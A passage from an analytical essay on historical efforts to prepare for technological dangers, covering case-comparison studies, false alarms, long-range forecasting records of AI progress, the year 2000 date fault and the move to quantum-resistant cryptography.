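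Szilárd's efforts, which Korzekwa rated for reference, scored highest at 7.24. Warnings about antibiotic resistance came closest at 7.11, and the supposed Soviet lead in missiles in the late 1950s came last at 3.22. The average was 5.6 with the two reference cases, Szilárd and Asilomar, and about 5.5 without them.

These scores are very uncertain. Korzekwa also gave each case a range that he thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the score he would give after several hours of research. On average, the top of the range was 80 percent higher than the bottom. A case with a range of 4.0 to 7.2, for instance, could belong anywhere in the top fifteen. Korzekwa rated every case himself, so we don't know whether a second person would have agreed.

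### How two weights decide the ranking

Lead time and feedback together carry 30 of the 44 points of weight. Korzekwa turned years into a score with a formula that gives 2.75 for no lead time, 7.1 for ten years and 9.6 for twenty. Consider two invented efforts:

| | Lead time | Feedback | Each of the other five | Weighted score | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort A | 9.6 (twenty years) | 7 | 3 | 6.9 | 4.5 |
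| Effort B | 2.75 (none) | 4 | 9 | 5.0 | 7.4 |

A's weighted score is (20 × 9.6 + 10 × 7 + 14 × 3) ÷ 44, or 6.9. B scores far higher on five of the seven criteria and would have a much higher unweighted average, but its weighted score is almost two points lower than A's.

In the real list, raising a case's lead time from ten years to twenty adds 1.14 points, enough to lift the tenth-place case to first. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how the rater dates the threat. AI Impacts credits Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, with warning about resistance in a 1945 lecture, more than twenty years before the first documented cases. But Fleming said in the same lecture that microbes had occasionally become resistant in patients' bodies. If Korzekwa scored the lead time as twenty years, changing it to zero would lower the case's score by 3.1 points and move it from first place to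 fifteenth. A longer lead time is defensible if the threat was widespread resistance, which came later, but thirty minutes is not long enough to settle such questions.

### Likeness and success

A high score means that a case resembles work on AI safety, not that the effort succeeded. Korzekwa noted whether the outcome of each case was known, but left this out of the score. The outcomes of some well-known cases show that the score has little to do with success.

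| Case | Score | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Preparations at the Fukushima nuclear plant | 6.74 | Three reactors melted down after a tsunami in 2011 |
| Paul Ehrlich's book *The Population Bomb* | 5.99 | The mass famines it predicted for the 1970s did not come |
| Asilomar | 5.70 | Scientists followed the rules, but there was almost no danger |
| Preparations for Hurricane Katrina | 4.18 | New Orleans flooded in 2005 |
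| Clair Patterson's work against leaded petrol | 3.74 | Countries phased out leaded petrol for cars |

Patterson, a geochemist, did as much as anyone to expose the spread of lead, yet he is near the bottom of the ranking. AI Impacts set his case aside because lead was already doing harm and the main obstacles were political. That is reasonable in a search for cases that resemble AI safety, but nobody can then use the ranking to learn whether such efforts usually fail.

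The scores for feedback are more informative. They averaged 3.8 and no case scored above 7, so people nearly always had some way of learning whether their precautions would work. Planners in New Orleans could learn from earlier hurricanes. The Swiss, who fortified the Alps against invasion, could study which weapons and tactics worked in other countries' wars.

AI Impacts offers two readings. Feedback may be abundant in most situations, in which case people preparing for advanced AI should expect some too. Or AI may be a rare exception, as argued by people who think there will be only one chance to control a very capable system.

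The nineteen rated cases don't show which of these readings is right, partly because efforts with feedback leave a longer record of trials and corrections, which makes them easier to find. People can also get feedback on parts of a plan but not on the whole. The Swiss, for example, got feedback on guns but could not test whether their mountain forts would deter an invader. The New Orleans case also shows that feedback doesn't guarantee success.

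### Six cases of self-governance

Loke looked for cases in which scientists or companies had set rules for themselves to reduce a risk to other people. During a summer fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk, Loke spent an hour or two on each of twenty leads and rated them on whether private actors led the effort, whether the risk fell on third parties, and whether it involved a technology. Seven cases looked relevant, but one, on an early American aviation law, had too little documentation.

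Besides Szilárd's campaign, Asilomar and nanotechnology, Loke discusses three later efforts in biology. Journals tried to restrict dangerous papers between 2001 and 2011, with low to moderate success. Synthetic biologists tried to agree on rules for their field and failed. Companies that make DNA to order agreed to screen their customers and the sequences they asked for. Loke judged the physicists of 1939 and 1940 and the biologists at Asilomar to be the most successful, and drew five factors from the comparison:

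- **Salient risk.** Recent events have made the danger seem real. The biology journals acted after the anthrax attacks of 2001, usually in response to an alarming experiment.
- **Threat of regulation.** Scientists or companies expect the government to step in if they do nothing. This was missing in Szilárd's case.
- **Small field.** Few people have to agree. Four companies controlled 80 percent of the market for made-to-order DNA.
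- **Gatekeepers.** Journals or large customers support the rules. Big drug companies pressed their DNA suppliers to screen orders.
- **Credentialed support.** A few eminent scientists back the effort, even if others object.

Loke presents these as factors that make self-governance more likely. But self-governance occurred in all six cases, so the cases can't show why it happens in some fields and not in others. That would require comparing them with fields where people saw a danger and nobody tried to organise. The cases can at most suggest why some attempts went better than others, and Loke warns that it was hard to isolate any factor even for that purpose.

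### What a few cases can establish

Suppose that a factor was strongly present in Loke's two most successful cases and absent from the other four, which is the clearest pattern that six cases with two successes could produce. If the factor had no connection with success and chance decided which two cases had it, the probability that those two would be the successes is 1 in 15, because there are fifteen ways to choose two cases from six. That is about 7 percent, which is too high to meet even the 5 percent threshold that researchers commonly use.

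Loke had five factors, and each was another chance for such a coincidence. If the factors were unrelated to one another, the probability that at least one would match perfectly by luck is 1 − (14/15)⁵, or 29 percent. In practice no factor matched this well. The same method shows how many cases researchers would need:

| Cases | Pattern | Probability of a pattern at least this strong by luck |
|---|---|---|
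| 6 | Factor in both successes and none of 4 failures | 6.7 percent |
| 10 | Factor in all 5 successes and none of 5 failures | 0.4 percent |
| 20 | Factor in 8 of 10 successes and 4 of 10 failures | 8.5 percent |
| 40 | Factor in 16 of 20 successes and 8 of 20 failures | 1.1 percent |

Ten cases are enough to detect a factor that is present in every success and absent from every failure, but few real factors fit that well. If a factor is twice as common among successes as among failures, which would be a large effect, twenty cases are too few and about forty are needed. These figures assume that the cases are independent. Loke's three later biology cases all took place in the same few years, amid the same fear of bioterrorism, so they provide less evidence than three independent cases would.

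A small sample can still refute a claim that something is always necessary. For example, Szilárd's colleagues agreed to withhold papers without any threat of regulation, which shows that self-governance does not require such a threat. Small samples are much weaker evidence about what usually helps.

### Technologies that people left alone

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases where someone could have gained a great deal from a technology but held back out of concern for others. The researcher Jeffrey Heninger has investigated nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials.

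Geoengineering here means spraying fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the earth. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the global benefit at roughly a thousand times as much by mid-century. Before 2006, scientists published only one or two papers a year on the subject because most considered it taboo. That year Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland for work on ozone, argued for taking it seriously, and by 2009 scientists were publishing more than fifty papers a year.

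Scientists proposed two outdoor tests of the method after 2010, and neither went ahead. Most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, so government agencies rarely funded it, and environmental groups campaigned against each test. AI Impacts describes the result as circular, because governments won't use the method until tests show it is safe, and opponents block the tests partly because nobody has shown it is safe. The opposition has since weakened a little, and in 2025 a British government agency agreed to fund small outdoor experiments on several ways of cooling the climate.

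In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that such trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. Nobody ran one for a COVID-19 vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual methods. Heninger attributes this to the incentives of the ethics boards that review medical research, which are blamed if a trial they approve goes wrong but get little credit if it goes well.

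AI Impacts concludes that social norms can hold back even very valuable technologies, especially when regulations back them up, and that scientists have the most influence while a field is young. It also notes that opponents keep citing old disasters. Critics of challenge trials, for example, still bring up the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

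The project picked these technologies because people had resisted them, so it can show that restraint is possible but not how often it fails. AI Impacts' most serious doubt is that perhaps nobody was strongly tempted to pursue them, since the benefits would have gone to the world at large and it is unclear how much any company or country would have gained. A large country might have gained about $10 billion a year from geoengineering, a small part of the global total. The estimate also rests on AI Impacts' view that the risks of geoengineering are much smaller than those of unchecked warming, a view many climate scientists dispute.

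Restraint is also not always a success, because it can achieve its intermediate goal and still increase total harm. If AI Impacts is right about challenge trials, the ethics boards protected a few volunteers, but many more people died as a result.

### Warnings that people ignored

The European Environment Agency, which advises the European Union, has published two volumes of cases in which governments responded late to a danger. The first, from 2001, covers fourteen hazards, including asbestos. According to the agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the editors asked each author when the first credible warning came and what the authorities did about it. The second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), adds cases including leaded petrol, mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan, and tobacco smoke.

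The editors chose most of the cases because people had ignored a warning that proved right, so readers can't use the collection to estimate how often warnings are correct. The editors found that there had been more than enough evidence to act much earlier, and that the companies responsible were slow to respond and sometimes obstructive. Many of the specialists the agency asked to write had been closely involved in their subjects. They knew the material well, but some had a stake in the conclusions.

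To fill this gap, the editors invited industry representatives to submit cases of needless precaution for the first volume, but judged none of them suitable. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* lists the dumping of sewage sludge in the North Sea and the year 2000 computer problem as candidates for later study. The second volume also includes successes, and PreventionWeb counts five stories that show the benefits of a quick response.

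### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume, Hansen and Tickner looked for cases that the first volume lacked, in which governments had regulated a risk that did not exist. They searched the literature, interviewed experts and found 88 claims of such cases. Most came from four works, several by critics of regulation. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against the risk and later scientific evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67 percent, that the risk was not real.

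| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The science is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| No government acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The claim considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms concerned food irradiation, a maize disease and swine flu. The swine flu case is the most instructive because the government had strong expert backing. In January 1976 a new flu virus infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. It resembled the virus of 1918, which had killed tens of millions of people. President Ford called in leading experts, who voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people had been vaccinated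 by the time doctors noticed that a rare paralysing illness was more common among those who had received the vaccine. By mid-December there were 107 reported cases of the illness, six of them fatal.

One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer. The advisory committee never properly discussed this, because some members thought distribution would take too long. Hansen and Tickner still consider the decision defensible given what people knew at the time. A stockpile would have cost nearly as much but would have spared most of the people the vaccine harmed.

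Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them should not prevent precaution. Their count of four false alarms in 88 cases is weaker support for this than it looks. They thought the science clear enough to call the risk real or the alarm false in 32 cases, and four of those, or one in eight, were false alarms. Another 32 cases were unsettled. If all of them proved false, the share would be 36 out of 64, more than half. That is an extreme assumption, and some of those alarms never led to regulation, but the不 share depends heavily on how the unsettled cases turn out. The 88 cases also include only alarms that somebody had publicly called false, so they can't show how common false alarms are among all warnings.

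In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) criticised the criteria used in an earlier version of the count, published by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. He objected that they had called risks "real" without evidence of harm, for example by assuming that children ate contaminated soil, or by treating a statistical association as a proven cause. Such criteria could classify an imaginary risk as real, which might explain why the count included so few false alarms. The published list gives this objection some support, because it counts the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk although American regulators consider it safe. Hansen and Tickner reply that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but that they have set out their reasons for anyone to check.

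The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of environmental regulation, raised a different objection in a commentary published by Cambridge Network. The group wrongly reported that Hansen and Tickner considered the MMR question unsettled, when they had listed it as an alarm on which no government acted. But it was right that the scare did harm, because parents stopped vaccinating their children, and a definition that requires government action leaves out harm caused by public fear alone.

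### Which warnings come true

Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes how the sociologist Allan Mazur checked 31 American health controversies from 1948 to 1971 against later science. Eighteen of the warnings were valid and thirteen were false alarms. That is a much higher share of false alarms than four in 88, mainly because Mazur did not limit his sample to cases where a government had acted.

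Mazur then looked for signs, visible at the time, that a warning would prove true. Warnings that began with ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution proved true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. Warnings that came alone proved true more often than those that came amid other health scares. True warnings did not differ from false ones in the amount or tone of their press coverage, or in how heavily they were promoted.

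Mazur's results cover only whether warnings were right, the first of the four senses of success. Edward Lawless, who compiled the controversies, started with more than 200 episodes and chose 45 for close study without strict rules. All of them had reached the news, so the sample leaves out warnings that nobody heard. Mazur's pattern also has exceptions. Rachel Carson wrote *Silent Spring*, her attack on the pesticide DDT, as an independent author and at a time of other scares.

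### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons of ways to control technology have mostly used a few cases chosen for what they might teach about AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) draws on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls, and Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to produce COVID-19 vaccines quickly. It concludes that binding treaties and looser cooperation can both work. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) compares nuclear non-proliferation, export controls and the ethics boards for medical research, and concludes that voluntary frameworks "consistently fail to constrain motivated actors".

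The two studies disagree about voluntary arrangements, and neither sample can settle the question because each includes only systems that achieved at least something. The biologists' pause of 1974 is a counterexample to the stricter view, though it lasted only seven months. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* presents ethics boards as a model for restraining dangerous research, whereas AI Impacts blames them for delaying vaccines.

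*The Law of Stop* (2026) covers a far larger sample, 1,213 reported AI incidents. In 972 of them, nobody stopped the system. A means of stopping it existed in 340 of these cases but went unused. The other 632 had no such means, usually because nobody had the legal or institutional authority. Only 126 would have needed new technology, so missing authority seems to have been a more common problem than missing tools.

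But the coders classified none of the 1,213 incidents as impossible to stop even in principle. Once an accident's cause is known, it is easy to imagine how someone could have prevented it, and a judgement that is the same for every incident can't help explain why outcomes differ. The sample also contains only reported incidents. A large number of cases makes luck a less likely explanation, but it doesn't correct for how people selected or judged them.

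### Agreement, and what a better sample needs

Loke and AI Impacts both find that support from recognised scientists helps people restrain a technology, and Mazur's results suggest that scientists' warnings are also more often right. But experts can agree and still be wrong, as with swine flu, and the European Environment Agency lists opposition from the scientific establishment among the reasons governments acted late.

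The salience of a danger also seems to help people act on it. Loke's most successful cases followed alarming events, and AI Impacts found that opponents of a technology still cited disasters from decades earlier. But Mazur's finding about press coverage suggests that the attention a danger gets is a poor guide to whether it is real.

The evidence is thinnest on timing. Loke recommends acting while a field is small, and AI Impacts thinks scientists have most influence early on, but salient events often come late. Hatz's review of work on the nuclear analogy describes brief periods when ambitious proposals become politically possible, although most still fail. None of these studies compares lead time with success. Korzekwa measured lead time but not success, and Loke did not rate lead time when judging success.

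The studies also share cases, so their agreement rests partly on the same evidence. Szilárd and Asilomar appear in both Korzekwa's survey and Loke's, and nuclear non-proliferation appears in Korzekwa's and in both recent comparisons of treaties and controls.

A better sample would start from a list compiled before the outcomes were known, such as every warning about a new technology in certain journals during a given decade. It would include warnings that proved wrong and warnings that nobody followed up. Lawless's original 200 episodes come closest to this, although they rely on the news. At least two people should rate expert backing, public fear and lead time from documents of the period, ideally without knowing how each case ended. Others should then record the outcome separately in each of the four senses.

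Scoring forty cases, with two raters each spending ten hours per case, would take 800 hours, or about five months of full-time work for one person. That is little work given the size of the decisions people base on the answer. Finding the cases would be harder. Korzekwa's search found no clear new example of early action in the strict sense, only six cases that might qualify on further investigation, so most of the forty would probably have to be efforts with shorter warning times. Researchers could then test whether success becomes more or less common as lead time grows, but for the longest lead times they would have to extrapolate beyond most of their data.

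## Timing, forecast records and two deadlines in computing

A long lead time helps only if people can tell roughly when a danger will arrive. People who expect it too early may pay for precautions that would have been cheaper later, and those who expect it too late may not finish preparing in time. Two ways to test how well people judge timing are to score old forecasts and to compare the year 2000 date fault, which had a known deadline, with the threat that quantum computers pose to encryption, which has no known deadline.

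### Why most old forecasts can't be scored

Luke Muehlhauser, who had commissioned Sinick's work at MIRI, returned to the question in 2019 at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). For *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, he searched for large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and concluded that it was hard to learn much from them.

Many of the forecasts were too vague to check. One from 1964 was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and people could disagree about whether a chess program counts. A 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000 can easily be compared with the actual figure, which was about 370.

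Even when forecasts were clear, forecasters seldom said how confident they were, which makes their records hard to judge. Being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed to be 50 percent sure, but a poor one for someone who claimed 90 percent. There was also usually no baseline, such as a poll of educated people at the time, so nobody can tell whether the questions were hard. Forecasters had little reason to put in much effort, because almost no one planned to check their answers.

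Studies can also score forecasts wrongly. One study, which Muehlhauser commissioned, treated each of more than 400 long-range forecasts as a guess at when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that an American deep-space network would have in 1985. The study marked it thirteen years wrong because the network already had those antennas in 1972. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the results.

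### Forecasts that people have scored

In 1967 the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. A panel of eight experts later judged about 45 percent of the forecasts accurate (Muehlhauser 2017). Kahn and Wiener were right about business computers but wrong about human hibernation. Muehlhauser thinks they expected 90 to 95 percent of the forecasts to come true, which would make them very overconfident, though he admits that their wording is ambiguous.

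Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of Open Philanthropy, judged three science fiction writers more favourably in *The track record of futurists seems fine*. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they were famous for their stories rather than their predictions, which reduces selection bias. Researchers he worked with searched the writers' non-fiction for predictions and scored those that looked at least thirty years ahead. Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time and Heinlein about 35 percent. Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov, whose predictions were often detailed and far from obvious. The blogger Dan Luu also examined futurists' predictions and judged their record quite bad, according to *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*. It is hard to tell whether being right half the time is good without a baseline for comparison.

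The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided several of these problems by asking precise questions and collecting probabilities. In 1988 and 1997 he asked how likely certain countries were to test and declare nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to borders. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022, and *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

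They used the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while always answering 50 percent scores 0.25.

| Subject | Specialists' average score | Other forecasters' average score |
|---|---|---|
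| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists were clearly better than other forecasters on nuclear weapons but no better on borders, where errors grew about two and a half times as fast as forecasts looked further ahead. A companion paper, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, gives another measure for the 25-year nuclear forecasts. Given one country that became a nuclear power and one that did not, specialists would have rated the first as more likely to do so about 97 percent of the time, and other forecasters 89 percent.

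Forecasts 25 years ahead can be good, but the evidence for this is thin. It comes from fifteen nuclear specialists, and only three countries on the list changed status (India, Pakistan and North Korea). Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance. A country also needs years and large plants to build a bomb, so specialists could see which countries had started. They would have much less evidence about a danger that depends on a sudden discovery, such as the discovery of fission.

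Some dangers have a yearly probability rather than a fixed date. Tetlock and colleagues point out that people often combine these probabilities incorrectly. If the chance of nuclear war is 1 percent each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. People who average the yearly figures get 1 percent and will see little reason to prepare.

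### Sinick's planners

Sinick's 2013 review, which Muehlhauser summarised in MIRI's *How effectively can we plan for future decades?*, looked at people who had tried to predict events decades ahead.

| Forecast | What it predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhenius, 1896 | Carbon dioxide would warm the earth, slowly and pleasantly | The physics held up, but emissions rose far faster and the warming does harm |
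| Norbert Wiener, from 1947 | Automation would make low-skilled workers unemployable and cause a crisis far worse than the Great Depression | No such crisis in the following decades |
| *The Limits to Growth*, 1972 | Society would probably collapse by 2100 if the use of resources kept growing exponentially | Too early to say |
| Norman Rasmussen's reactor study, 1975 | A reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation | A core partly melted at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979 |

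Sinick at first thought *The Limits to Growth* was a failed prophecy by young authors with no forecasting credentials, but he changed his mind after reading it. The book made conditional claims, discussed at length whether new resources could replace old ones, and contained no significant prediction that had proved wrong. He concluded that many of its critics and defenders had misrepresented it.

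Sinick thought that Wiener, a mathematician, had gone wrong by relying on one big idea and not adjusting to the evidence. When a commenter asked what evidence Wiener had ignored, Sinick replied that he no longer remembered and might not have had good reasons for the claim.

Sinick set the Rasmussen study aside because it made many small predictions about one specialised field. It may deserve more attention, although it was more useful as a guide to what might fail than to how often. Its rate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years implied one about every three centuries across the roughly seventy American reactors then running. One happened within four years, at Three Mile Island, though a single accident can't prove that the rate was wrong. The study had also rated small leaks and operators' mistakes as a larger danger than the burst main pipe that engineers worried about most. At Three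 Mile Island, a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening.

The review suggests that careful, conditional reasoning and attention to other people's objections help, but these are impressions from a few cases. Arrhenius's example shows that acting on a forecast that is only partly right could be harmful. If governments had believed him, they might have burned coal faster to bring about the warmer climate he welcomed.

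### How forecasts of AI have fared

Katja Grace, who wrote the studies of Szilárd and Asilomar, also surveyed 352 AI researchers in 2016 about when machines would manage 32 specific tasks. Levermore (2023) checked the answers six and a half years later and judged that ten of the tasks had been done, compared with the nine or so the researchers had expected by then. Their Brier score was 0.21, and it would have been worse if they had put every date 1.5 times further away or closer.

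Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, and this time the researchers predicted badly. Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, counted nine tasks that machines achieved earlier than the researchers had predicted. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10 percent chance of being achieved so soon. Machines could already do some of these tasks when the researchers answered. ChatGPT achieved five others about three months later, although the researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years.

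Alexander suspects that many respondents give a number that sounds right for a hard problem, regardless of when they are asked. Between the two surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later, about half as far as it would have moved if respondents had kept it the same number of years away. The wording of a question also affects the answers a great deal. In 2016 the median date for machines that could do every task better than people was 2061, but for machines that could do every occupation it was 2138. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes a gap of more than 69 years between similar questions in a later survey.

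The good result for 2016 also depended on which forecast dates had passed. The same researchers gave machines an even chance of proving theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals by 2066. Levermore could not yet count this forecast as wrong in 2023, but AI reached that standard by 2026, forty years early. Anyone who had used the survey to decide when to prepare for AI mathematicians would have started decades late.

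Researchers brought their forecasts forward as AI improved. In the 2023 survey reported by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than the 2022 survey had forecast. Some forecasts were still too late. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey in which more than a thousand researchers expected AI to solve a famous open mathematical problem in about 2054. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

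Todd compared his own and other people's forecasts with eighteen months of progress.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems | 32 percent (Todd) | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23 percent (Todd) | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
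| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on political questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one.

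One faster trend explains most of these misses, so they are less independent than they look. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters also underestimated AI the most in a separate 2022 tournament.

Shorter-term forecasts have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviewed a survey that asked for AI benchmark scores at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent and the result was 40.7, although forecasters underestimated the score on a computer security test by 20 points. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth and employment, as Todd acknowledges. People can often forecast AI progress a year ahead, but in longer-term forecasts, progress has mostly come sooner than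 predicted, which leaves less time to prepare.

### A deadline everyone knew

Early programmers saved space by storing years as two digits, which mattered when a punched card held only eighty characters. A program written this way would treat the year 2000 as 1900 and might calculate the age of a woman born in 1970 as minus seventy. The American programmer Bob Bemer warned about this in print in 1971, 29 years ahead, but hardly anyone acted. Companies expected to replace their programs long before 2000 but kept using them. Most of the repair work took place after 1995.

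Estimates of the worldwide cost ran from $300 billion to $600 billion, of which the United States spent about $100 billion. Very little failed when the date came. A ground station for American spy satellites had trouble processing data for a few days. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Two of them ended their pregnancies as a result, and four others had babies with the condition after the hospital told them their risk was low.

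Critics soon asked whether most of the money had been wasted. Italy, Russia and South Korea had started late and done much less, yet they suffered little more than the United States or Britain. Many small American businesses had also waited to see what broke. The Australian economist John Quiggin used such evidence to argue that repairing most systems after they failed would have been cheaper.

Defenders reply that these countries depended less on old custom programs. The countries also benefited from other people's precautions, because they used software and equipment that international suppliers had already corrected for more demanding customers.

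Engineers could set a computer's clock forward and watch it fail, so the fault was certainly real. But if most systems had needed urgent repair, the countries that did least to prepare should have had visibly more trouble, even with free help from suppliers, and they did not. The spending was easiest to justify for banks, power companies and pension offices, where even a short failure could harm many people. Nobody recorded how much of the total went to such systems, so the share wasted is unknown.

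The year 2000 problem was well suited to late action because the date was fixed, the cause was known and tests gave immediate feedback. AI Impacts, which rated its similarity to AI safety a middling 5.76, judged it easy to address even for people who started relatively shortly before the deadline. Starting early still had advantages. The US Social Security Administration noticed the fault in 1989, when a program that worked with future dates went wrong, and had its main systems ready about a year before the deadline, while other organisations were competing for scarce programmers. But a company that had repaired all its programs when Bemer first warned of the problem would have discarded many of them before 2000.

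### A deadline nobody knows

When people visit a bank's website, their browser and the bank use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key over an open line. The security of this cryptography depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any reasonable time, such as finding the factors of a very large number. In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, showed that a quantum computer, which calculates with quantum states called qubits instead of ordinary bits, could solve these problems quickly. Nobody has yet built a quantum computer large enough to break the cryptography this way.

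Cryptographers began looking for replacements well before the threat was close. In 2006, they held the first conference on codes that quantum computers could not break. AI Impacts also rated Open Quantum Safe, a later project that develops such codes in open-source software, and gave it 6.80, the second-highest score among the new leads in the survey. It scored well because people were preparing for a novel threat that seemed decades away.

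In December 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers everywhere to submit designs and to attack one another's. It accepted 69 designs for the first round. Two of them withstood years of scrutiny before researchers broke them in 2022. In February a researcher showed he could break Rainbow, one of the finalists, in a weekend on a laptop. In July two mathematicians broke SIKE, another candidate still under consideration, in about an hour on a single processor core.

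The competition therefore produced feedback on protection against large quantum computers, even though none exists. People can immediately test whether a new code resists ordinary computers, but they have to rely on theory to judge whether it would resist a large quantum computer. An unbroken design may also fall to a new kind of attack, and AI now makes discoveries in cryptography too. Partly for this reason, NIST chose methods based on more than one kind of mathematics. It published three standards in August 2024 and chose a backup method for exchanging keys in March 2025.

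Organisations have replaced some uses of the old codes much faster than others. Browser makers and large internet companies can update their software centrally, and by late 2025 Cloudflare reported that more than half of the human web traffic it handled used the new key exchange. Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or a software update, are much further behind, as are factory controllers and other equipment that people rarely update. The American and British governments have both set 2035 as the target for finishing the replacement.

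That target may be too late. In 2019 two researchers estimated that breaking a common form of encryption would take 20 million qubits. In 2025 one of them, Craig Gidney of Google, cut the estimate to fewer than a million. That is still far more than any existing machine has, but the reduction came from better methods, so anyone tracking only the size of the machines would have missed it. In March 2026 Google set 2029 as the deadline for its own switch, citing progress in both hardware and methods of attack. A company need not think an attack is likely by then to set such a deadline, because the damage from one would be severe.

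### When to start

An attacker can copy encrypted messages today and read them once a quantum computer is available. The deadline therefore depends on how long the messages must stay secret. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, expressed this as a rule. Let *x* be the number of years that data must stay secret, *y* the years needed to replace the old encryption systems, and *z* the years until a quantum computer can break them. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, some of the data will be exposed.

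If an organisation needs seven years to replace its systems, its latest safe starting date is the year the machine arrives, minus seven years, minus the number of years its data must stay secret.

| Data must stay secret for | Machine arrives in 2032 | Machine arrives in 2040 | Machine arrives in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (some payment details) | 2024 | 2032 | 2042 |
| 10 years (business plans) | 2015 | 2023 | 2033 |
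| 25 years (medical records) | 2000 | 2008 | 2018 |

A hospital should start now, even without a good forecast, because the table shows that its safe starting date has passed even if the machine takes until 2050. Forecasts matter much more for the payment company, which could safely wait until 2042 under the last estimate but is already late under the first.

A hospital that misses the date still benefits from doing the work. Suppose it starts at the beginning of 2027 and finishes at the end of 2033, and the machine arrives at the beginning of 2040. Anyone who has copied the hospital's traffic could then read nineteen years of records that should still be secret, those made from 2015 through 2033. Each year of delay adds another year of records, so starting five years later would expose twenty-four years' worth.

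The hospital could hardly have started in 2008, though, because it had nothing reliable to switch to. An earlier competition might have helped, but it might also have chosen worse codes, because the main new standard for exchanging keys relies on mathematics that researchers developed mostly after 2005. This is the early half of Collingridge's dilemma, when people know too little to choose well.

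Some early users limited the risk by combining a new code with an ordinary one, so that an attacker would have to break both. Google and Cloudflare did this when they tested SIKE in real web traffic in 2019. When SIKE failed three years later, the ordinary code still protected the messages. OpenSSH, a program that administrators use to control remote computers, adopted a similar combination in 2022, before NIST had chosen its winners. Its developers had to redo some of the work when they later switched to the new standard, but in the meantime their users were protected against anyone storing their traffic.

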